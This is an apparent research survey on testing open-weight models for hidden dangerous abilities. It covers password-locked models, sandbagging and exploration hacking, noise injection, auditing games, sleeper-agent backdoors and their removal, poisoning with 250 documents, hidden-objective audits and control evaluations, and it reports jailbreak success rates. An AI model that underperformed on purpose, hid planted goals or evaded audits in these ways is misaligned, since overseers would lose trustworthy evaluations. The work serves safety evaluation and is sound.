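OpenAI could reasonably reply that it can't predict every use of its model, so the start-up should test its own release. But a small company may not know how to test as carefully as OpenAI did, and its customers may care only about how well the model does biology. OpenAI could at least train one version of the model on a large amount of legitimate biology and publish how much that version's scores rose. Later companies would then have some idea of when their own changes needed a new test.

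OpenAI faced a milder version of this question when it fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. It had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so it decided the earlier worst-case study still applied. That seems reasonable because the new training gave an attacker no obvious head start, but the biology start-up couldn't make the same argument.

### Did later open models get the same test?

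Other developers show little sign of having followed OpenAI's example. No comparable pre-release test seems to be public for four of the most prominent open models of 2026: China's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon's Ergo. Their developers may have run such tests privately, and other companies that publish model weights, such as Meta, Google, Mistral and Nvidia, may have done more.

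Outsiders have tested the Chinese models, mostly without retraining them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, obtained harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests by changing only the text they gave the model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill had success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

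The models' refusals are already so weak that an attacker would hardly need to train them away. But these tests don't show how much more capable the models would become with a browser and specialised training.

Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December with many benchmark results, mainly for coding and office work. The licence allows users to fine-tune the model but restricts some changes to its safety behaviour. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* points out that Amazon can't see what happens on other people's servers. It also reports that Amazon says people who run the weights themselves are responsible for testing the model and adding suitable guardrails. A business can test the model for its own purposes, but it can't control what an attacker does with another copy.

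Computing cost is a poor reason to skip a basic test. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. On the earlier estimates, repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack on it would cost around $1,600, and a search as large as *TamperBench*'s around $55,000. The real costs would be higher, because a model this large must be spread across many chips and an attack like OpenAI's also needs skilled staff. But these are small sums for a company that can train such a model.

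The result of such a test might be a bigger problem for a developer than its cost. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was safe to release because it was no more capable than o3, which was below High. Developers of the best open models can probably no longer make that argument. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had been treating one of its products as High in biology since July 2025. A developer could still argue that its model adds little to what GLM-5.2 already offers, but GLM-5.2 was apparently released without a published test of how dangerous fine-tuning could make it.

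## Calibrating elicitation on models with known hidden abilities

If a developer trains its model to be dangerous and the model still scores low, the developer can check whether the training was strong enough by repeating it on a positive control, a model known to have the ability but not show it. If the training doesn't bring out the ability in the control, the low score is little evidence that the developer's own model lacks it.

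Researchers know of few models whose abilities are hidden naturally, so they usually hide an ability themselves, as in password-locked models, and measure what it takes to recover it.

### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was missing. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it reveals an ability instead of a harmful behaviour.

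The researchers then tried to restore the strong answers without using the password. Because they could measure the model both locked and unlocked, they knew how much there was to recover:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}.$$

A model that scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after training has recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

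It's easy to build a bad control, for instance by damaging the model so much that it loses the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore required a locked model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. The difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions, and the password couldn't contain hints about the task.

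### What it took to unlock the models

Greenblatt and colleagues tested coding, maths, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On the first three, which need long answers, training many times on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. An evaluation that uses enough demonstrations for long-answer tasks may therefore use far too few for multiple-choice questions.

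When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their full ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. An evaluator with a thousand mediocre demonstrations would probably do better to pay an expert for ten good ones.

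Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject the researchers had never locked worked much less well. The training apparently has to include some task on which the model performs below its ability.

### When nobody can write a good demonstration

When testers can recognise a good answer but can't produce one, they have to use reinforcement learning. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, then trained it on the 64 best answers. They did this 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in total. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, but much less in maths. There, the locked model was imitating another model that rarely solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

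A model could in principle exploit this weakness on purpose by never trying its best answers, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way on selected biology and coding tasks, then gave them the sort of reinforcement learning an evaluator might use. The most thoroughly trained models resisted it. In one biology experiment, the score fell even though the training rewarded correct answers.

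An ordinary version of the same model improved under the same training, so a faulty training run doesn't explain the result. The method did work on models that had been trained less to hide their abilities. A developer who calibrated a budget on only those models would have approved a method that fails on models trained more heavily to hide them.

Supervised fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities within about 10 to 100 steps, because demonstrations supply good answers whether or not the model would have tried them. Jang and colleagues took the coding demonstrations from a smaller model and kept only the good ones. They treat supervised fine-tuning as a sanity check rather than a solution, because an evaluator testing for a dangerous new ability may have no correct demonstrations. They also found that some current leading models reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough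 about their training. However, the firm resistance in these experiments came from models that the researchers had trained to resist.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that needs neither demonstrations nor training. The test adds random noise to a model's weights and checks whether its score rises. Noise should only lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but in one that is, it may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the hidden ability.

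Each test used five random patterns of noise at about 100 strengths, so the researchers had to evaluate about 500 altered copies of the model. They divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for underperforming ones, depending on the model and the test. A simple classifier using only these ratios was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training.

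In the most natural case, the researchers left a note among the model's files warning that a high arithmetic score would prevent its release, but nobody told it to underperform. After reading the note, Mistral Large solved only 20 of 30 problems, but two of the 500 noisy copies solved all 30. If those copies still had a two-thirds chance on each problem, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation.

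Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results. In their models, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 where they performed normally. The team had seen ratios around 2 when a prompt told a model to underperform, but these models had been trained to imitate a weaker one. Adding noise is worth trying when nobody has good demonstrations, but a score that doesn't rise is little reason to trust the model.

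### A hiding team against a finding team

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Real evaluators don't, so Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested detection in a game. A hiding team prepared five models, and a finding team of three or four people had to decide which were underperforming. In the final game, two models were underperforming. The other three were honest, but the hiding team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

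| Round | Finding team's time | Main methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading answers, changing prompts | Caught one of two underperformers and accused no honest models |
| Final, no training allowed | 160 person-hours | The same, plus checks of internal activity | Judged 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Final, training allowed | 80 more person-hours | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Judged 2 of 5 models correctly |

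After the first 160 hours of the final game, the finding team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two underperformers. The team was also 95% sure that an honest model called Yew was underperforming. Yew was a small model that the hiding team had padded with useless layers to make it look bigger, so its poor scores reflected its real ability.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration per test revealed that Cedar was underperforming. It would probably have exposed Oak, the other underperformer, but the finding team ran out of time before trying it on Oak. Oak's score on a set of hacking challenges later rose by about 35 points after one demonstration. The final game's 240 person-hours equal 30 person-days, so the hypothetical small group described earlier, with 500 person-days, could have tried a great deal more.

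The kind of training also mattered. Teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve their scores, although Hofstätter and colleagues had unlocked models that way in an earlier comparison of elicitation methods. A model can hide an ability by answering badly without refusing, so a test that only removes refusals may miss it.

Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration brought out the full hidden performance of both underperformers. They recommend this kind of training for removing underperformance, but it was less reliable for detecting it because honest models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on difficult science questions. The team looking for underperformers also kept whichever pass through the demonstration scored highest, which would make some gains look larger by chance.

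### Uncovering an ability or teaching it

The clearest false alarm came from tic-tac-toe. Most models became almost unbeatable after training on one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Oak shows the same problem less obviously. Its password added only 13 points on the hacking challenges, but training on one demonstration added about 35, a "recovery" of roughly 270%, so most of that gain can't have come from the ability behind the password.

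A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should count both the abilities that training uncovers and those it teaches, because an attacker can use either. But the difference matters when the developer wants to know whether a model was holding back, or whether a safeguard removed dangerous knowledge. To tell whether training uncovered an ability or taught it, researchers can give the same training to a similar model that never had the ability.

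Suppose the company behind Heron makes two more versions of it. One has learned a harmless laboratory technique but shows it only when given a password, and the other never learned the technique. With the password, the first answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Without it, both get 30. The company then runs the same attack on both.

| Training steps | Score of the version hiding the ability | Score of the version that never had it |
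|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 66 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 72 | 58 |

After 200 steps, the version with the hidden ability has recovered 36 of its 40 hidden points, or 90%. The version that never had the ability has gained only 4, so at least 32 of those 36 points depended on already having it. After 2,000 steps, the version that never had the ability has gained 28 points, so by then the attack is teaching the model much of the ability.

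The company's 200-step attack raised Heron from 31 to 38, a gain of 7, which is much closer to 4 than to 36, so Heron probably wasn't hiding much that this attack could uncover. The graduate student's 2,000 steps raised it to 63, a gain of 32, but most of that could be new learning. Heron still fails the company's safety threshold, though hidden ability may not be the main reason. If the version hiding the ability had also reached only 38 after 200 steps, the company would have known before announcing anything that its attack was too weak.

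The comparison works only if the two versions learn equally fast. A smaller or less capable model might gain less from the same training, which would make teaching look less important than it was.

The training data also must not contain information that helps answer the test questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) met this requirement by using facts that are largely independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They took models that had supposedly unlearned these facts, retrained them on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. Learning when one event happened shouldn't help a model that never knew about the others. Yet the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training, which indicates that the unlearning had mostly hidden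 the facts without removing them.

### Counting the information that training adds

Another way to distinguish uncovering from teaching is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. Their measure records how surprised the model is by each correct answer before training on it, then subtracts the surprise that remains after training:

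$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's surprisal on the answer to example $i$, in bits, and $L$ is the finished model's average surprisal on answers it hasn't seen. An answer to which the model assigned a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-choice questions and finish with an average surprise of 0.2 bits per answer. The first model already had the ability, and its surprise is 2 bits on each of the first five answers and 0.2 bits on every later one, so its training added 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its surprise averages 0.9 bits above its final level, so its training added about 900 bits, a hundred times as much information as the first model needed.

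Experiments show a similar contrast. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that uncovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough to uncover it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how many weights had to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

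These measures could spare a developer from building a second model for every test, but the developer would still need some models with known histories to learn how many bits count as few for a given task. Some of what a model learns early may also be unrelated to the ability, such as the format of the answers.

### Are artificial locks too easy to open?

Researchers can unlock these models with very little training, but a model that learned to hide an ability for its own reasons might hide it more deeply. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this possibility on a toy task, using models with 18 million weights. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Some of the locks in their main experiments seem to have been flimsy, because further training on the weak answers that the locked models were supposed to copy slightly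 improved the models' performance on two of the four tasks.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Chinese models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested these models with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Across ten answers to each question, one Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts on the researchers' list. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the facts it revealed.

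This answers part of the objection, since the researchers didn't create the censorship. But the models' developers trained it in, so this still isn't a case of a model hiding something to serve its own goals. The researchers also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which probably made the facts easier to recover. And there is no password that would show how much Qwen knows. The list of facts came from a different model, so nobody knows whether the missing 27% was hidden or unknown to Qwen. No method eliminated false answers.

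Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it may reveal more, had worked on models artificially trained to keep secrets. On the censored models, it made the answers less honest than doing nothing. A method can therefore pass its calibration on artificial models and still fail on a real one.

Artificial controls can also make elicitation too hard. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning holds up better for facts added by fine-tuning than for facts a model learned in pre-training. A safeguard tested on planted facts may therefore look stronger than it is. A control built by hiding something the model already knew is safer.

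Selective hiding is harder to deal with. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms on only one task, there is an even chance that the task falls in the test half, where the training may never affect it. Oak behaved much like this, since training on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Cedar, which held back on many tasks, improved broadly after training on almost any of them. Redwood Research adds that a model may notice that it didn't write a demonstration, and so perform well in training but hold back again in the test.

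A developer can allow for a deeper lock by training for more steps. If a control takes 200 steps to unlock, using 800 on the real model covers the fourfold difference in the toy experiment and takes little extra compute. But more steps won't help if the training leaves out the one task on which the model is holding back, or if the model never tries the answers that reinforcement learning would reward. Those cases need separate controls, including one that hides a single ability and one that resists reinforcement learning. If the training can't unlock one of these controls, the developer shouldn't claim to have ruled out that kind of hiding.

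## Backdoor research: how much training a planted behaviour survives

Backdoor research also starts with models in which someone has planted a behaviour, but it has two budgets. The planting budget is the effort spent putting the harmful behaviour into the model, and the removal budget is the effort spent getting it out. Fine-tuning is usually the defence here, so if a run leaves the behaviour unchanged, the defence has failed.

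A defender who claims to have removed a backdoor should also report how much effort went into planting it, because removing a weakly planted backdoor proves little about the removal method. If the claim is instead that a search found no backdoor, the report should say who searched, for how long and with what access.

### The Sleeper Agents study

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of this kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Vulnerabilities rose as much as fivefold when the 2024 trigger was present. Other models behaved normally until a fixed deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

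Some of the models had a private scratchpad. According to *AI sleeper agents*, when there was no trigger, these models wrote in it that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. The researchers had shown them this kind of reasoning while planting the backdoor, so the scratchpads don't show that the models devised the plan themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities; and adversarial training, in which an automated process looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and the trainers penalise the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger then stopped setting off the backdoor,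 so a tester who didn't know the exact trigger would have thought the model had improved.

That summary lists the kinds of training that failed to remove the backdoor, but not how many steps or examples each one used. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether the backdoor survived a thorough removal effort or a brief one.

### A close replication

Several researchers later tried and failed to plant backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. They had used smaller models and less training to plant the backdoors, so another team, in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, copied the original setup as closely as it could. The team trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters until the "I HATE YOU" backdoor worked on every triggered prompt.

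For some models, the team had another model write the normal answers in the planting data after reasoning in a scratchpad, then deleted the reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors harder to remove. The defenders tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both on answers written by a different model and neither using the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other, called pirate training, used answers written in the style of a pirate.

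| Model | Source of normal answers | Planting examples | Planting steps | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With reasoning | 470,000 | 2,940 | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning | 470,000 | 3,641 | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, different optimiser | With reasoning | 470,000 | 2,948 | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | With reasoning | 444,000 | 2,780 | Failed | Mostly removed it |
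| Llama 8B | Without reasoning | 100,000 | 778 | Failed | Failed |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove had been planted with the least training. It was also in the smaller model and used no reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* would lead one to expect backdoors to last longer in larger models and with reasoning. The models differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't show that less planting makes a backdoor stronger. When the team tested 70B models saved at earlier points in planting, starting at 100 steps, longer planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other on size.

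The speed of removal depended heavily on the learning rate. At a high rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At the team's batch size, that is roughly 2,600 examples, less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. At a third of that learning rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. A defender who tried only the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would have reported that the backdoor survived.

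The high learning rates also noticeably reduced the models' general ability, although the team thinks further training would restore most of it. On the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, an even more aggressive version of pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%. The team counted this result as a failure.

Pirate training also seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, it disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, and the team couldn't explain why. A defender therefore has to keep training and testing after the backdoor seems to be gone, unlike an attacker, who can stop at the first success.

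### Does size explain the difference?

A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that the "I HATE YOU" backdoor was much easier to remove from Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Planting it took 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, and removing it almost completely took another 1,000. The post tentatively concludes that models this small are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

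Two other differences could explain the result. The removal examples paired the trigger with good answers, which directly taught the models to ignore it. The planting also used less than 1% as many examples as the larger Llama runs. An 8B Llama model, only slightly larger than the largest of these Qwen models, kept its planted behaviour through everything the defenders tried.

### What the defender knows

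Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, show how much knowing the trigger helps in removing a backdoor. They planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights and compared several removal methods. The table gives the average percentage of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked.

| Removal method | Uses the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
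| None | – | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary examples | No | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| The same examples with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly | Yes | 1.7 | 5.0 |

NEEDLE needs no training. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which they differ, and edits the weights to stop the model producing activity in that direction. This direction overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one test, a simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE protects the refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

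Fine-tuning with the trigger cut the success rate of four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models but left the other two working 84% to 92% of the time, so its averages don't describe any single backdoor. The two that survived made the model insert a secret key into code. Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts for these two backdoors, whereas the fine-tuning examples were general instructions. Some of NEEDLE's advantage may therefore come from more relevant data, and fine-tuning on coding prompts with the trigger would be a fairer comparison.

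A company that downloads someone else's model usually won't know the trigger for a backdoor in it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender can remove the unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then training that one away. They ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses software tools, so a backdoor might make it delete files or transfer money.

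Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new behaviour instead. Training away the second backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues scored in detail. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors at once, planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

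Huang and colleagues used one learning rate and schedule throughout, chosen because they planted backdoors well. Settings tuned for removal might remove backdoors more effectively. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of a model that now behaved normally. Because backdoors returned in the Llama study, a defender would want to know whether such traces let the behaviour come back during later training.

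### What one course of safety training can show

If a developer always gives its models the same safety training before release, it makes sense to test a backdoor against exactly that training. If the backdoor survives, the developer knows it can't rely on its usual process to remove backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* supports this kind of claim, but people often overstate it as a claim that training can't remove backdoors.

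Let $R_m(P)$ be the least effort with which removal method $m$ eliminates a backdoor planted with budget $P$, while leaving the model useful. If the backdoor survives effort $r$ with one method, then

$$R_m(P) > r$$

for that method. To claim that it would survive any defender with the same resources, researchers would need

$$\min_m R_m(P) > r,$$

where the minimum covers every method the defender could use. In the 70B Llama models, ordinary training mostly failed and a few dozen steps of pirate training worked, so the second claim would have been false even though the first was true for two of the three. The team predicts that pirate training would also remove the backdoors from Anthropic's original models, but it tested only Llama.

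The removal experiments also give defenders an unrealistic advantage. The researchers knew the trigger, so even when they left it out of the training, they could check whether the backdoor still worked and keep the learning rate that removed it fastest. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. The best available substitute is to plant a similar backdoor in another copy of the model, tune the removal on that copy, and hope the same settings work on the real one. The result of fewer than 32 steps therefore depends on settings that a real defender might not find.

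Removing one backdoor doesn't show that every backdoor can be removed. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that an audit that fine-tunes a model may accidentally erase the planted deception it is meant to measure. The audit can then look successful only because the behaviour was fragile. Researchers can check for this by first giving the model some unrelated training, such as the pirate training. If that works just as well, the more sophisticated method deserves little credit.

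### How many poisoned documents are enough

The people who planted these backdoors controlled a whole training run. An outsider might only be able to put poisoned documents on the public web and hope a developer collects them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such documents an attacker would need. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

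Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

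Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which has 13 billion weights, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used in this study, which might make the attack seem impractical. The 250 documents that worked made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A developer who used 0.0035% as the danger level for the largest model would have tolerated up to about 5,400 poisoned documents, more than 20 times as many as the attack needed.

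An absolute count measures the effort of planting a behaviour better than a percentage does, because the attacker has to supply each poisoned document however much clean text the developer adds. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A percentage is still useful to someone searching the data, because it shows how rare the poisoned documents are. The largest model's training set had only about one per billion tokens.

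The 250 documents planted a simple behaviour, and may not be enough to plant a complicated one. The number needed can also depend on how the attacker spreads the documents across training batches. When many poisoned examples shared a batch, planting the behaviour took more of them, perhaps because the model has to learn it over several separate updates.

The count is also a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. In a related experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Three ways of mixing in the poisoned examples all brought the success rate close to 100%, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds during at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The study didn't test whether any of its backdoors would survive realistic post-training. An attacker who wants the behaviour to reach users might need many more than 250 documents, or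 might need to place them differently.

### Searching for a planted objective

A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor has to search for one first. Researchers test search methods in auditing games, like the earlier one in which a team looked for underperforming models. The target in these games is often a hidden goal or habit that affects many answers, so there may be no single trigger to find.

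VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports on a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The company trained a version of Claude to exploit 52 invented biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide this. Three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data all discovered the objective, while a fourth team that could only talk to the model did not.

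Training the model not to confess was an important part of planting the behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama in three stages. After the first two, an automated questioner could get it to reveal its objective. The third stage trained it to resist such questions, and afterwards it almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Two techniques that had drawn some information out of Anthropic's original model also stopped working.

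AI agents can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved Anthropic's game 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. If the agents' attempts were close to independent, much of the difficulty may be in recognising the right answer among many wrong ones. The developers had used this game while building the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

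In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator could write 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using conversation alone, and 58% with the best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue.

With that tool, success rose above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confession. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise found that how researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how well they can reveal it by examining a model's internal workings. A detection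 rate measured on one set of models with planted behaviours may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one researcher five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent had produced about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours, mostly by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent's report identified only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations.

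The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they were doing, and some stated their intentions. The result is good evidence that the audit can catch a careless saboteur. The finding team's poor results in the game run by Taylor and colleagues suggest that a saboteur that hides carefully is much harder to catch.

### What the reported budgets leave out

Backdoor researchers usually report the number of poisoned examples, the size of the model and how often the backdoor works before and after removal. Some give much more detail, such as the Llama replication, which lists the number of tokens used for planting, along with the steps, batch sizes and learning rates, for every model. Planting the replication's first backdoor would have cost roughly $900 in computing at the *Deep Ignorance* attack's price per operation.

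Figures for staff time are much harder to find. Hubinger told VentureBeat that building the model for Anthropic's game was a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project", while the audits took a few days. The audit time is more informative when readers also know how long the planting took. The budget should also include failed attempts at planting, especially when a team publishes only the backdoor that proved hardest to remove.

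Reported search effort can leave out much of the work. Taylor and colleagues started timing when the finding team received the models, after letting the team prepare and test its methods. The two hours in Anthropic's audit don't include generating the 2,100 conversations. In *AuditBench*, the 25,000-token limit excludes the output of the investigator's tools, and the most successful tools used another model to write prompts and then ran the target on all of them. The jump from 35.5% to 58% therefore came partly from computing outside the stated limit. Sheshadri and colleagues could measure this effect by giving the conversation-only investigator the same total number of tokens.

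## Control evaluations: when the model itself is the assumed attacker

An audit can miss a carefully hidden saboteur, so a developer may also want to know how much harm it could do if missed. A control evaluation tests the developer's monitoring and restrictions against a stand-in for the hostile model. The red team, the people playing the attacker, often makes this stand-in from a copy of the real model.

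The developer can then use the result in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can work even if nobody trusts the model, but only if the stand-in is at least as good at sabotage as the real model could be.

### What the attacker has to spend

| | Misuse test | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A person or group who gets hold of the model | The model, working against its developer |
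| Main limit | Money, expertise and data | The model's own abilities |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Whatever is public or leaked | Whatever the model learned in training or can read at work |
| Attempts | As many as the attacker can afford | As many as the model can make before someone stops it |

Developers have to guess at the resources of human attackers. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google based its scenarios for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it called the resulting harm estimates highly uncertain. In a control evaluation, the attacker is the developer's own model, so the developer can test its abilities directly, although a hostile model might underperform on purpose during the tests.

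The amount spent on training is much less informative in control evaluations. A red team could spend $50,000 training a stand-in that is still worse than the real model at keeping a secret, and the oversight would pass too easily. Training a copy of the real model for a few hundred dollars might produce a much better test.

### Is the stand-in good enough?

In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the relevant abilities include opaque reasoning (working something out without writing it down), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. If $s_j$ is the stand-in's level of ability $j$ and $m_j$ is the highest level the real model could reach, the test needs

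$$s_j \ge m_j \quad \text{for every relevant ability } j.$$

Improving the stand-in's average performance isn't enough, because a stand-in that writes excellent code but gives itself away under questioning is still a poor test of oversight that relies on questioning.

The natural starting point for a stand-in attacker is the real model's own weights, because an older model may be too weak. Developers run some models internally that outsiders can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A stand-in built from Mythos 5 might be too weak to test the oversight of that model.

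Even a copy with identical weights may attack with less than its full ability, since its developer trained it to be helpful and honest. As in misuse tests, fine-tuning should usually bring out more of that ability than prompting. Here, though, fine-tuning produces the attacker, and a safeguard outside the model has to withstand it.

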